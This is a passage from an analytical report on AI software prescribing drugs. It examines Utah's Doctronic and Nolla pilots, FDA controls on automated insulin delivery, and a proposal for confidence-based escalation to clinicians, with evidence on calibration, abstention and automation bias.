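The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy addressed this in its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has obtained. A full medical record can also show falling kidney function in someone taking metformin, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant, or a hospital letter stopping a drug whose prescription is still active. The office acknowledged that such information matters most in long-term illness, the kind of illness Doctronic treats.

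The office then compared the pilot with ordinary practice. Emergency doctors often prescribe without a full record, telehealth companies refill drugs for patients they have never met, and Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill based on their own files. The office conceded that these comparisons are incomplete, since an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a pharmacist may know them.

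The memorandum set out three options.

| Option | What Doctronic would have to do |
|---|---|
| A | Obtain the patient's record, or have the patient attend a free telehealth appointment, before the AI can renew |
| B | Recommend both, and record the reason if the patient declines |
| C | Nothing new |

The office recommended option B, arguing that option A would shut out patients without a regular doctor, about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate. This overstates how many people A would exclude, because it would exclude only those who had no retrievable record and also declined a free video or phone appointment with a doctor. Some people would decline, but the office did not estimate how many.

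It also argued that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which records matter most. The same memorandum later calls for extra safeguards for several drugs still on the list.

- It asked Doctronic to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats and can itself cause dangerous ones.
- For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, it wanted questions about bleeding, stroke symptoms, new painkillers and planned procedures before every refill, with any "yes" going to a physician. Patients would start with a 30-day supply, see a physician at about 90 days and have a review twice a year, with current blood tests on file.
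- The software would not renew short courses of steroids. Patients on long-term prednisone would see a physician at day 60 and then every three months.
- Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at day 90.

These rules are sensible, and they show that the original list had not excluded every drug for which recent test results matter. They also address the board's complaint about patients going months or years without assessment more directly than the April letter did, because they set dates for visits. The memorandum proposed no equivalent dates for most other drugs, such as statins and antidepressants.

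About four months after the pilot went live, the office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service. The terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that any doctor–patient relationship existed and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. They also disclaimed liability for harm from delayed care, which would have affected a patient left on an ineffective drug for three months. The pilot agreement, however, had preserved patients' right to seek legal remedies. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals under the pilot.

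According to the slides for the board, the changes to the pilot include clearer liability terms and stronger requirements for records. Flecainide and butalbital (a barbiturate used in headache tablets) are no longer on the list, according to the FAQ.

### The harm from lapsed prescriptions

The state's best counter-argument is that an unrenewed prescription also interrupts effective treatment. The office cites estimates that link failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 US deaths a year. It also notes that a new patient in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, a delay that software could cut to minutes.

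No one knows how many of those deaths faster renewals could prevent. The total includes people who stop taking their drugs for reasons that a renewal cannot fix. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription, but he included patients who cannot afford the drug. At three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

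An invented example shows how closely the benefits and harms of renewal by software could match. Suppose that, among 1,000 patients who renew in the usual way, 100 run out of tablets for two weeks each, a total of 1,400 days without treatment. Software eliminates those gaps but renews an ineffective drug for some patients whom a doctor would have switched, and each mistake lasts for the 90 days of the renewal. Sixteen such mistakes would cancel the benefit, or 47 if renewals lasted 30 days. So when the software lacks information, a shorter renewal would keep the patient on treatment while limiting the harm from a mistake.

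Lapses are also a weaker argument for removing the doctor than for offering the service. A patient who requests a renewal with a week's tablets left loses no treatment by waiting a day for a physician, so the waiting time in the earlier delay formula is effectively zero. For a patient who has already run out, a Utah pharmacist can often dispense an emergency supply of up to 30 days or the last quantity. Doctronic could use that supply to cover the wait for a doctor. The main remaining reason to withdraw review would be the cost of doctors' time, which is a serious consideration in a state where all but five counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas.

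### How far the pilot has got

According to ABC News, physicians were still reviewing every order in early July 2026, and the company expected to move to automated refills soon. According to the FAQ, the new threshold is 250 prescriptions per drug group, and the AI office must still approve each move to phase two. The FAQ does not report that any group has moved.

The 12-month agreement ran until October 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can extend a pilot by 12 months, up to twice, but it says that Doctronic's won't be extended automatically and that the office must decide whether to continue it. The FAQ doesn't record that decision. Without an extension, the legal relief ends. The published results come from prescription renewals that a physician checked first, so they contain no evidence about how the software performs alone.

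### First prescriptions for acne

Nolla's software makes a harder decision than Doctronic's, because no clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen a drug. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported the launch on 5 October. The state compensated for the added difficulty by limiting what the software can do. It assesses the patient's acne, checks a list of exclusions and follows a fixed pathway to a treatment applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin or azelaic acid. It cannot prescribe tablets, hormonal treatment or isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that can cause severe birth defects.

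Fixed rules, called hard stops, block or escalate requests from patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne or a known reason to avoid the drugs. These rules do not depend on the judgment of a language model, which might override a warning. They still require accurate answers from patients, and a patient may not know that she is pregnant.

The FAQ describes three stages.

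1. Two independent Utah physicians approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. Physicians review prescriptions weekly, after the software has issued them. To reach this stage, the company must show at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops across hundreds of cases.
3. Physicians audit at least 10% of cases each month, plus every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement.

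Nolla's plan has several advantages over Doctronic's original one. It sets a numerical standard and counts missed hard stops separately, so a good average cannot make up for a dangerous prescription. A severe adverse event or critical system failure must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and either one returns the software to full physician review. Under the Doctronic agreement as signed, the office would first ask the company for more reports and a plan to fix the problem.

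An agreement rate of 96% would meet the 95% threshold, but it would be modest evidence. If physicians agreed with 288 of 300 prescriptions, for example, the true rate could plausibly be between 93% and 98%. Software with a true rate of 94% would still reach 95% in more than a quarter of such tests. The physicians may also agree because there is little to disagree about. With only a few mild treatments and the difficult patients excluded, a program that gave everyone the same cream might score nearly as well, as in the Australian prostate trial. The state could check this by calculating how often physicians would agree with that program.

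The four disagreements in every 100 prescriptions would matter more than the 96 agreements. The disagreements would be harmless if either of two creams would have suited the patients, but if all four patients needed tablets, the software would have given them too weak a treatment. Some could develop scars during the weeks that acne creams usually take to show whether they work. Comparing the software's choice with the physician's on the day of the prescription cannot detect undertreatment in patients whom the physician also misjudged, so Nolla would need to follow up, perhaps with photographs after 12 weeks, and count how many patients had improved and how many had needed something stronger from the start.

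## Automated insulin delivery

Many people with diabetes wear a device that gives them insulin without anyone approving the dose, whereas in Utah doctors start by approving every prescription the software writes. An automated insulin delivery system measures glucose, calculates how much insulin the wearer needs and makes a pump deliver it. A doctor has already chosen insulin for the patient, so the system sets only the dose. It is the best-established case of automatic administration, so it shows what researchers and regulators demanded before a machine could give a drug.

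Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can lead to seizures and unconsciousness, while too little lets blood glucose rise. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, so if delivery stops for several hours they can develop ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that can kill. People with type 2 diabetes usually still make some insulin, although many eventually need injections.

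### How the loop sets a dose

A sensor under the skin estimates glucose about every five minutes and sends the reading to the controller, the software that calculates the dose. Control-IQ, a controller made by the US company Tandem Diabetes Care, then forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead. If the forecast is too low, it reduces or stops the steady background flow of insulin. If the forecast is too high, it increases the flow and can add a correction dose. A basic formula for a correction is

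correction = (forecast − target) / sensitivity − insulin still active

Sensitivity is how far one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose, and a clinician estimates it beforehand. Suppose a woman's glucose is 190 mg/dL and rising by 1 mg/dL a minute, so the forecast for 30 minutes from now is 220. Her target is 110, her sensitivity is 50, and 0.8 units from an earlier dose have yet to act. The formula gives (220 − 110) / 50 − 0.8 = 1.4 units.

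Control-IQ gives only 60% of a calculated correction, here 0.84 units, and waits at least an hour before giving another. This caution makes sense because a pump cannot take back insulin it has injected. If 0.84 units is too little, the next glucose readings will show it, and the pump can add more later.

The system also needs a plan for when its sensor stops sending readings. Omnipod 5, a tubeless pump made by Insulet, switches to a limited mode after 20 minutes without data, according to a copy of its FDA summary on Innolitics's website. Treatment is less precise in this mode, and the pump delivers insulin at no more than the preprogrammed background rate. Full automation resumes when a valid reading arrives.

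### What the wearer still does

Glucose rises faster after a meal than injected insulin can lower it. Wearers therefore enter an estimate of the carbohydrate in each meal, and the device suggests a dose for them to accept or change. Before exercise, an Omnipod 5 user can choose a setting that reduces insulin delivery and temporarily raises the glucose target to 150 mg/dL. Wearers also replace the sensor and the infusion set, the tubing that carries insulin into the body.

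Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat the wearer, or a parent, as the main person overseeing the system from hour to hour. That person can check a doubtful reading with a finger-prick test, override a dose or switch off the automation. Clinicians review the stored data about every three months and adjust the settings, while manufacturers look for recurring faults. Gaube and colleagues warn that automation can make users less vigilant, and that some may trust the device over their own symptoms.

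A clinician could not practically review each dosing decision in advance. With a glucose reading every five minutes, or 288 a day, spending one minute on each would take almost five hours a day for a single patient.

### From the hospital to the home

Researchers removed human involvement in stages. The review *Diabetes Technology* reports that in two of the better-designed trials between 2008 and 2011, staff copied every sensor reading into the controller and typed every command into the pump. A 2012 trial with 38 patients automated both tasks, using a laptop wired to the sensor, but the patients stayed in a clinical setting. *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed-loop system over 3–4 weeks* (Thabit, Elleri and colleagues, 2015) then pooled home trials in which 40 adults and adolescents slept with the system running unsupervised.

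Utah's pilots also loosen supervision in stages, but they rely mainly on whether doctors agree with the software. The insulin researchers could measure patients' glucose at every stage, so they did not need to treat a clinician's opinion as the right answer.

### Two randomised trials

*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) tested Control-IQ at seven US university centres. *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues, 2025) tested a later version, Control-IQ+. Both trials assigned two-thirds of participants to the automated system. Time in range is the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

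| | Type 1 diabetes | Type 2 diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 168, aged 14 or over | 319 adults |
| Length | 6 months | 13 weeks |
| Comparison group | Pump and sensor without automation | Usual insulin method plus a sensor |
| Time in range, automated group | 61% to 71% | 48% to 64% |
| Time in range, comparison group | 59% to 59% | 51% to 52% |
| Difference in HbA1c | −0.33 percentage points (about −4 mmol/mol) | −0.6 percentage points (about −7 mmol/mol) |
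| Severe hypoglycaemia, automated group | None | 1 patient |

In the type 1 trial, the automated group gained about two and a half hours a day in the target range. Both groups had a pump and a sensor, so the gain came from the automation. Everyone completed the trial, according to the review *New closed-loop insulin systems*. One person in the automated group had ketoacidosis.

Later trials had similar results. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven of them and found an 11.75 percentage point gain in time in range (confidence interval 9.5 to 14.0). Time spent below 70 mg/dL during the day did not clearly fall, so most of the benefit is less time with high glucose.

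The type 2 result is harder to attribute to automation. The comparison group kept taking insulin as usual, some by injection, so part of the difference may come from having a pump. That group was still useful, because its HbA1c also fell, by 0.3 points, compared with 0.9 with automation. Tandem funded the trial. Pasquel, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Insulin Delivery in Adults With Type 2 Diabetes*, tested Omnipod 5 without a comparison group, so their result includes any improvement that would have happened anyway.

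Healio's *Automated insulin delivery provides range of glycemic benefits in type 2 diabetes* (2025) reports that 30% of the automated group in the type 2 trial reported an adverse event, compared with 16% of the other group. Failed infusion sets, which people who inject insulin don't use, caused most of the device-related events. The commentary in ACP's *In insulin-treated T2D, automated insulin delivery reduced HbA1c without increasing hypoglycemic events* (2025) notes that users must be attentive and able to troubleshoot.

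Both trials were too small to measure rare emergencies. The automated group in the type 1 trial had no severe hypoglycaemia in about 56 patient-years, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about five episodes per 100 people a year. *Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology* followed users for 12 months and found lower rates of severe hypoglycaemia and ketoacidosis than earlier studies had. This is reassuring, but the earlier studies covered different people, some treated many years before.

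### What the FDA required

Tandem asked the FDA to authorise Control-IQ in July 2019, and the agency agreed that December. No earlier device was similar enough to serve as a precedent, so the FDA created a new class, which it set out in its order *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022). The class covers software that calculates drug doses from glucose and other measurements and commands a connected pump. It belongs to the middle of the FDA's three risk categories, on condition that each device meets a list of "special controls". Among other things, the manufacturer must:

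- provide clinical data for every intended use, from the kinds of people who will use the device, and for each type of insulin unless it can justify leaving one out;
- show in a separate study that these people can operate it safely;
- show that treatment stays safe when the sensor or pump loses contact;
- accept glucose readings only from sensors, and command only pumps, that the FDA has cleared for the purpose, unless the agency agrees to an alternative;
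- store a record of commands, faults and alarms, and of whether anyone acknowledged the alarms;
- agree with the makers of the connected devices who will handle complaints and investigate harm.

Children may not use the device unless evidence shows that they can use it safely. The FDA can also require the manufacturer to keep collecting data after launch to look for rare harms.

None of these controls requires a clinician to approve individual doses. The FDA instead required evidence about the whole system, including its users, and restricted the software's inputs and outputs. The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets separate rules for the sensors, because a controller that accepted readings from any sensor could give a dangerous dose even if its calculations were correct.

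Because the FDA required data on every use, it did not clear Control-IQ+ for adults with type 2 diabetes until February 2025, five years after the original authorisation. By contrast, Utah's agreement with Doctronic covered 192 drugs from the start. A new manufacturer can now avoid the full process that Tandem went through if it shows that its controller is equivalent to one already on the market and meets the same controls. The FDA (2025) cleared an Omnipod 5 algorithm this way in December 2025.

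A device that meets the controls can still make errors. When the FDA granted the first authorisation, it warned that wrong calculations and delays in delivery "can still occur", MobiHealthNews reported.

The FDA later issued broader, non-binding advice in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), which covers devices that adjust a treatment according to a measurement from the patient's body. The FDA recommends limits on the delivery rate, on how quickly that rate can change and on the total dose, including any drug that has yet to act. It also advises manufacturers to test the device in the worst conditions they can foresee and, if a fallback needs someone to respond, to consider how long that person will take. For controllers that use machine learning, the FDA gives little specific advice and asks manufacturers to discuss their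 plans with the agency.

A device can hold a measurement steady by giving more and more of a drug, so the usual alarm does not sound even as the patient gets worse. The FDA therefore recommends showing users how much drug the device has been giving as well as the measurement it is controlling.

### How these systems fail

In November 2026, the FDA announced that Tandem was recalling some of its Mobi insulin pumps because they could falsely report a blockage and stop delivering insulin until the wearer acknowledged the alarm and restarted the pump. By 28 October, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). Calculating an injury rate would require the number of pumps in use.

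The feature that caused these injuries was meant to protect people. Stopping insulin delivery is the right response to an overdose, but someone with type 1 diabetes who sleeps through the alarm could then go without insulin for hours. Omnipod 5 is safer in this respect because it can keep giving insulin when its sensor stops sending readings. Designers have to consider what happens to the patient if the device stops and nobody responds.

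Some Omnipod pods had a different fault, a small tear in the tubing that let insulin leak out instead of entering the body. The manufacturer began recalling Omnipod 5 pods in March 2026, and by May the affected products also included two older types of pod, according to epocrates' *Omnipod Pod recall* (2026). Webull, an investment platform, relayed a count of 24 serious injuries and no deaths by 20 May. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* gives the recall the agency's most serious rating.

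The pump cannot detect the leak directly. According to the FDA's recall record, an alert can appear because glucose stays high while automated delivery has reached its limit. The glucose sensor can therefore reveal the fault, since the leak does not affect its accuracy. But the leak can also continue without any alert, so wearers and clinicians have to treat unexplained high glucose as a possible pump failure.

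Other faults include:

- A software defect in Tandem pumps paired with one type of sensor could trigger an unexpected correction dose and cause hypoglycaemia (the recall record in AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026*).
- Medtronic's MiniMed pumps can deliver too much insulin when they are higher than the infusion site and too little when they are lower, according to an FDA entry on the website Beudamed.
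- A sensor can read falsely low when the wearer lies on it, which Gaube and colleagues list among the known limitations.

An infusion-set failure also caused the only case of ketoacidosis in an earlier trial, *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes*. Most of these problems are mechanical, and only the Tandem defect involved an unwanted dose from the software. Randomised trials could easily have missed them. If a fault seriously injures one user in a thousand each year, a trial that follows 112 users for six months has about a 5% chance of including even one case. Finding such faults depends on users recognising and reporting them, and on logs that let engineers work out which component failed.

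### Blood pressure and anaesthesia

The FDA guidance also covers pumps that adjust vasopressors based on blood pressure and machines that adjust an anaesthetic based on electrical activity in the brain. Like automated insulin delivery, these systems have the advantage of drugs that act within minutes and monitors that run continuously. A doctor or nurse is also usually in the room.

However, blood pressure and brain activity are less direct measures of what matters. Blood pressure can be on target while the organs get too little blood. Brain activity is only an indirect sign of how deeply unconscious someone is, and other drugs or electrical surgical tools can distort the reading. Two automatic devices may also interfere with each other. If one gives too much anaesthetic, blood pressure falls, and the other may respond with more vasopressor. The pressure then looks normal while the patient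 is getting too much of both drugs.

In sepsis, a system that automates the nurse's adjustments to the vasopressor is much easier to check than one that automates the doctor's choice of blood-pressure target. A monitor shows within minutes whether the pressure has reached the target, but it can't show whether a different target, or more fluid, would have given the patient a better chance of survival. The AI Clinician was designed to judge which treatment would improve survival.

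### Why insulin is easier to check

| | Insulin dose | Vasopressor dose | First antibiotic | Antidepressant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the effect becomes measurable | Within minutes to a few hours | Within minutes | Usually after a day or more | After weeks |
| Effect of a higher dose | Lowers glucose further, by an amount clinicians can estimate | Raises blood pressure, but less predictably in severe illness | None that helps if the bacterium is fully resistant | Uncertain for any one patient |
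| What a dose limit prevents | Most large overdoses | Most large overdoses | Overdose, but not the wrong drug | Overdose, but not the wrong drug |
| Who can step in | The wearer, at any time | Bedside staff, at any time | Hospital staff, or the patient at home | The patient, usually without knowing whether the drug will work |

The largest difference between automated insulin delivery and software that chooses drugs is the speed of feedback. An insulin controller receives about 16,000 glucose readings in eight weeks, while treatment with an antidepressant over the same period yields roughly one observation of whether the drug worked. This difference has little to do with the disease. The model that chooses among five classes of diabetes drug also aims to control blood sugar, but its developers judged each choice by HbA1c about a year later. A controller can start with a poor estimate of a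 patient's needs and improve it within hours, whereas software that chooses a drug has to be right much more often at the first attempt.

A wrong dose is also easier to correct than a wrong drug. If an insulin dose is too small, the controller can give a little more. Raising the dose of ceftriaxone will not make it work against MRSA, so software that chose the wrong antibiotic has to switch drugs, and it needs evidence that the first one failed. Fever and blood pressure provide some evidence, but they can stay abnormal for a day or two on the right drug or improve for reasons unrelated to the drug.

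A hard limit likewise protects patients from dangerous treatment but not from undertreatment. This is true of an insulin pump's dose limit and of Nolla's short list of acne creams, which makes a dangerous prescription unlikely. Limiting an antibiotic's dose also does not shorten the delay in effective treatment when the bacterium resists the chosen drug.

A patient who can switch a device off also needs to know when to do so and have something to use instead. An insulin user can see a high reading, confirm it with a finger-prick and inject by hand. A patient at home with a kidney infection can stop taking an antibiotic, but the infection then goes untreated unless someone supplies a better drug.

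Antibiotic treatment becomes more like automated insulin delivery once the laboratory reports which drugs work against the bacterium. Software could then compare the current drug with the result and alert a doctor to a mismatch within minutes, though too late for the first dose.

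## A proposal that AI should prescribe only when it is confident

Software that picks an antibiotic or an antidepressant lacks the quick feedback that lets an insulin pump act alone, so it needs another basis for prescribing without a clinician. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose that the software prescribe when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise refer the case to a clinician.

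LaRocco and colleagues set three conditions. The software's confidence must be calibrated, so that when it reports 95% confidence it is right about 95% of the time. When it escalates a case, it must state whether its confidence is low because several drugs are reasonable or because the patient is unlike those in the training data. It must also record how it reached each decision. They accept that software meeting these conditions would resemble supervised decision support more than an independent prescriber. Their central point is that the minimum conditions for safety leave little room for autonomy.

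### What the clinician would see

| Situation | What the software does | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | Issues the prescription | A record of the decision, for later audit |
| Several drugs are reasonable | Escalates | The competing drugs, with the software's relative confidence in each |
| Patient unlike the training data | Escalates | The patient's clinical data and no recommendation |

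For one hypothetical patient with depression, past evidence shows little difference between sertraline and escitalopram, and more data would not change that. The software shows both drugs, and the doctor can ask her which side effects she most wants to avoid. A second hypothetical patient with depression also has a rare metabolic disease that hardly appears in the records used to build the model. Any ranking for him would be a guess based on other kinds of patient, so the software abstains. LaRocco and colleagues want the recommendation hidden in cases like his because automation bias would do the most damage there.

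Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. LaRocco and colleagues concede that real patients often present both, which may make the distinction unstable in practice.

### Deriving a threshold

LaRocco and colleagues do not give a number for the threshold, but the earlier delay formula can supply one. Review saves pcD − r, where *p* is the chance of a wrong drug, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches, *D* the delay a wrong drug causes and *r* the wait for review. Earlier, *p* was an average over all patients. If the software estimates it for each patient, it should escalate when

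p > r / (cD)

Suppose a wrong antibiotic delays effective treatment by 48 hours, a reviewer catches half of the errors and a review takes one hour. On average, review saves more time than it takes when the chance of error is above 1 / (0.5 × 48), or about 4%, so the software should prescribe alone only when it is at least 96% confident.

Suppose the software estimates the risk of a wrong drug at 3% for a group of patients, but the true risk is 10%. The table shows the average delay per patient.

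| | If the risk is 3% | If the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Software prescribes alone | 1.4 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Clinician reviews first | 1.7 hours | 3.4 hours |

Skipping the review loses a net 1.4 hours per patient, although the software's figure implies a saving of about 17 minutes. Among 1,000 such patients, 100 get the wrong drug. A reviewer would have caught 50 of those errors, but nobody is looking for them because the software never escalated these cases.

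In the formula, harm grows evenly with time, so the fortieth hour without effective treatment is as harmful as the first. If harm instead grows with the square of the delay, the threshold falls to about 0.1% and the software should escalate nearly every patient. If the early hours matter most, and a 48-hour delay does only ten times the harm of a one-hour delay, the threshold rises to about 18%. The formula also leaves out the possibility that reviewers replace a right drug with a wrong one. If they do so for 5% of correct choices, and each error delays effective treatment by 48 hours, the threshold is about 13%. A drug that can kill justifies a much lower threshold than delay alone would.

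The formula also has a problem with each of the two kinds of uncertainty. When several drugs are equally reasonable, a clinician can seldom tell which one will fail. If *c* is only 5%, the threshold is 42%, so review would rarely save time. The better reason to escalate these cases is that the patient may prefer one of the drugs. When the patient is unlike the training data, *p* is unreliable, so comparing it with any threshold gives little protection. The software would need a separate test to detect such patients.

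### What 136 prescribers thought

LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 US clinicians who can prescribe, three-quarters of them physicians. Few wanted AI to prescribe without a clinician's sign-off. At most 5% supported this for new prescriptions, whatever the drug's risk or the patient's complexity. Support was highest for refilling low-risk drugs, at 23.5% for patients without complex conditions and 14% for patients with them.

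When asked how much calibrated escalation affected their willingness to permit AI prescribing, 67.4% of survey respondents chose the strongest answer, that they would not permit it without such a mechanism. The question had no option for people who oppose AI prescribing in any form, so some who chose this answer may oppose it even with the mechanism. Low support elsewhere in the survey suggests that many respondents were opposed in any form.

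The survey is also weak evidence about calibration itself. It defined calibrated escalation as stopping when the software's confidence falls below a threshold, which badly calibrated software could also do, and it did not explain "calibrated". Respondents then rated the safety of two kinds of software relative to software that never escalates, on a scale where 3 meant equally safe. Software labelled "calibrated" averaged 3.71 and software labelled "uncalibrated" averaged 2.06. It is odd to rate software that sometimes stops for a doctor as less safe than software that never does. Some respondents may have worried about false reassurance, but others may have taken "uncalibrated" to mean "faulty".

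The answers about the display are more informative, because the survey described both situations in plain words.

| Preferred display | Several drugs are reasonable | Patient unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Competing drugs with relative confidence | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Patient's clinical data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |

Prescribers clearly distinguished the two, but most did not choose abstention for the unusual patient. More than a third still wanted to see the options, which LaRocco and colleagues would withhold.

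The survey then described a patient who had a serious reaction to a drug that AI had prescribed. In two of the four versions, the software issued the prescription without showing its confidence, which was low in one and high in the other. In the other two, it showed its low or high confidence and escalated the decision to a clinician, who agreed and wrote down why. Respondents rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5, regardless of what a court might decide.

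In all four versions, participants on average held organisations (the AI company, the regulator and the health system) more responsible than individuals (the clinician and the patient). The gap was smallest when the software had escalated with low confidence. When the software had not escalated, participants held the AI company 0.29 points more responsible if confidence had been high than if it had been low. When it had escalated, they held the clinician 0.16 points less responsible if confidence had been high.

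The comparison makes clinicians' case against carrying the blame look stronger than it is, because it averages their score with the patient's, and respondents held the patient least responsible every time. LaRocco and colleagues also conclude that clinicians accept more responsibility when the software discloses its uncertainty. But in the versions where it did, the clinician had also reviewed and approved the prescription, which is reason enough to hold them responsible.

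Most respondents came from one university hospital system, and LaRocco and colleagues expect that the answers lean negative. The survey records opinions about imagined software, so it can show what prescribers might accept but not whether the proposal would protect patients, which depends on how reliable the confidence figures are.

### How reliable stated confidence is

The best recent evidence comes from medical test questions, most of them about diagnosis. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol, a leading language model, and Jev, a model that generates no text and only assigns a probability to each listed answer. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) then tested Jev and similar models on joint and immune diseases. The table shows what would happen if a hospital accepted every answer given with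 at least 90% confidence.

| Model and test | Answers accepted | Correct among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, rheumatology exam in Spanish | 76% | 98.5% |
| Jev, rheumatology cases | 25% | 84.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna, rheumatology cases | 42% | 95.5% |
| Jev, general medical exam | 53% | 93.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol, general medical exam | 93% | 85.9% |
| Jev, difficult published cases | 17% | 75.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol, difficult published cases | 71% | 91.1% |

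Only the first row has an error rate below the 4% in the antibiotic example. The same model with the same cut-off did far worse on descriptions of patients than on exam questions, although the second row covers only 13 accepted answers. A hospital therefore cannot validate a threshold on one task and use it for another. It also cannot move a threshold between models. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) found error rates from 1.7% to 12.8% among answers with at least 90% confidence, depending on the model.

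Difficulty probably explains much of this. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that language models are most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. A safety threshold based on that confidence would let through errors on hard cases and send easy ones to the clinician unnecessarily.

Even badly calibrated confidence can help rank answers by how likely they are to be correct. On the general exam, GPT-6 Sol's average confidence was 97.3% and its accuracy 82.7%, but the more confident half of its answers were about 94% correct, as good as Jev's. A developer could therefore set the cut-off from measured results instead of taking the stated confidence at face value. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, an appraisal of models that predict antibiotic resistance, accepts this use if the developer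 has tested the cut-off on outside data. It rules out a threshold that assumes a predicted 0.3 means a 30% risk, as the delay formula does. An accuracy of 94% would also fall short of the 96% that the antibiotic example requires.

Models' confidence is least trustworthy in the two situations that LaRocco and colleagues want to separate. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence stays far too high on rare diseases. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests judgments of how urgently patients need care, pooled repeated answers from three leading models. The pooled answers came closer to the experts' views than any single model's did, but on ambiguous cases they still expressed much more certainty than the experts did.

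Jev also shows that the conditions can conflict. It outputs probabilities directly, which can be compared with a confidence threshold, but it gives no reasons for a clinician or an auditor to examine. A language model can give reasons, but they may not reflect how it reached its answer.

### When software abstains

A low confidence score helps only if the software then declines to prescribe. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5, an older model, was well calibrated on the original questions, with an average confidence of 81% and an accuracy of 83%. When the researchers replaced the right answer to each question with "insufficient information", GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time.

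The test is a little unfair, because a question can contain plenty of information even when the right answer isn't listed. GPT-5's confidence also fell to 69% on average, and wrong answers with at least 80% confidence were 19% of the total. An 80% confidence threshold would have stopped most of its errors, even though the model seldom abstained on its own. So the rule that stops the software should be outside the model. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) reports that an explicit option to abstain also helps, and does more than a larger model or cleverer prompting.

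Software can also ask for more information when it is unsure. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let three models diagnose, ask for one more fact, or pass the case to a clinician. All three models received the same 200 sets of findings from invented patients, and they did not all choose the same action in 137 of them. One model, Qwen, asked for more in half of the cases where it already had every available fact. When Qwen could only decide or abstain, it made 32 wrong diagnoses and 105 correct ones. With all three options, it avoided 14 of those wrong diagnoses but lost 43 of the correct ones. It also made new mistakes, so its overall error rate barely changed.

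Even well-chosen abstention affects the clinician who takes over. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 US clinicians to treat written cases of patients struggling to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease or some combination, and software gave a prediction for each. For one group, the software withheld its wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician.

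| Decisions where the software was mostly wrong | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatment but not the missed treatment. When the software showed no prediction for a disease, clinicians may have taken this as a hint that the patient didn't have it, although they had all confirmed that it didn't mean that. The effect seemed concentrated among clinicians who had not used such software before.

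This matters for the proposal because missing a treatment delays effective care, and the formula assumes that *c* is the same after an escalation as in ordinary review. The software in this experiment still showed its other predictions, which may have drawn attention away from the hidden ones. A screen with no recommendations might have less effect, but someone should test that before relying on it as the safe fallback.

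### Calibration after deployment

A threshold that works at first can stop working even if the software doesn't change. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems, none of which chose drugs, at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. All four had passed validation, and nobody altered the models or their thresholds during that time.

The calibration slope is the useful measure here. It is 1 when predictions are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. For software that predicts sepsis, the slope was 0.99 at validation, 0.86 in the first six months and 0.69 after that. The software's ability to rank patients fell much less at first, from 0.80 to 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, and then to 0.75. A hospital that monitored only the ranking would have noticed the problem late. If the 0.69 slope and its accompanying intercept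 describe a single fitted line, patients with a predicted risk of 3% had a true risk of about 6%. In the antibiotic example, an error of that size could let a case that needs review skip it.

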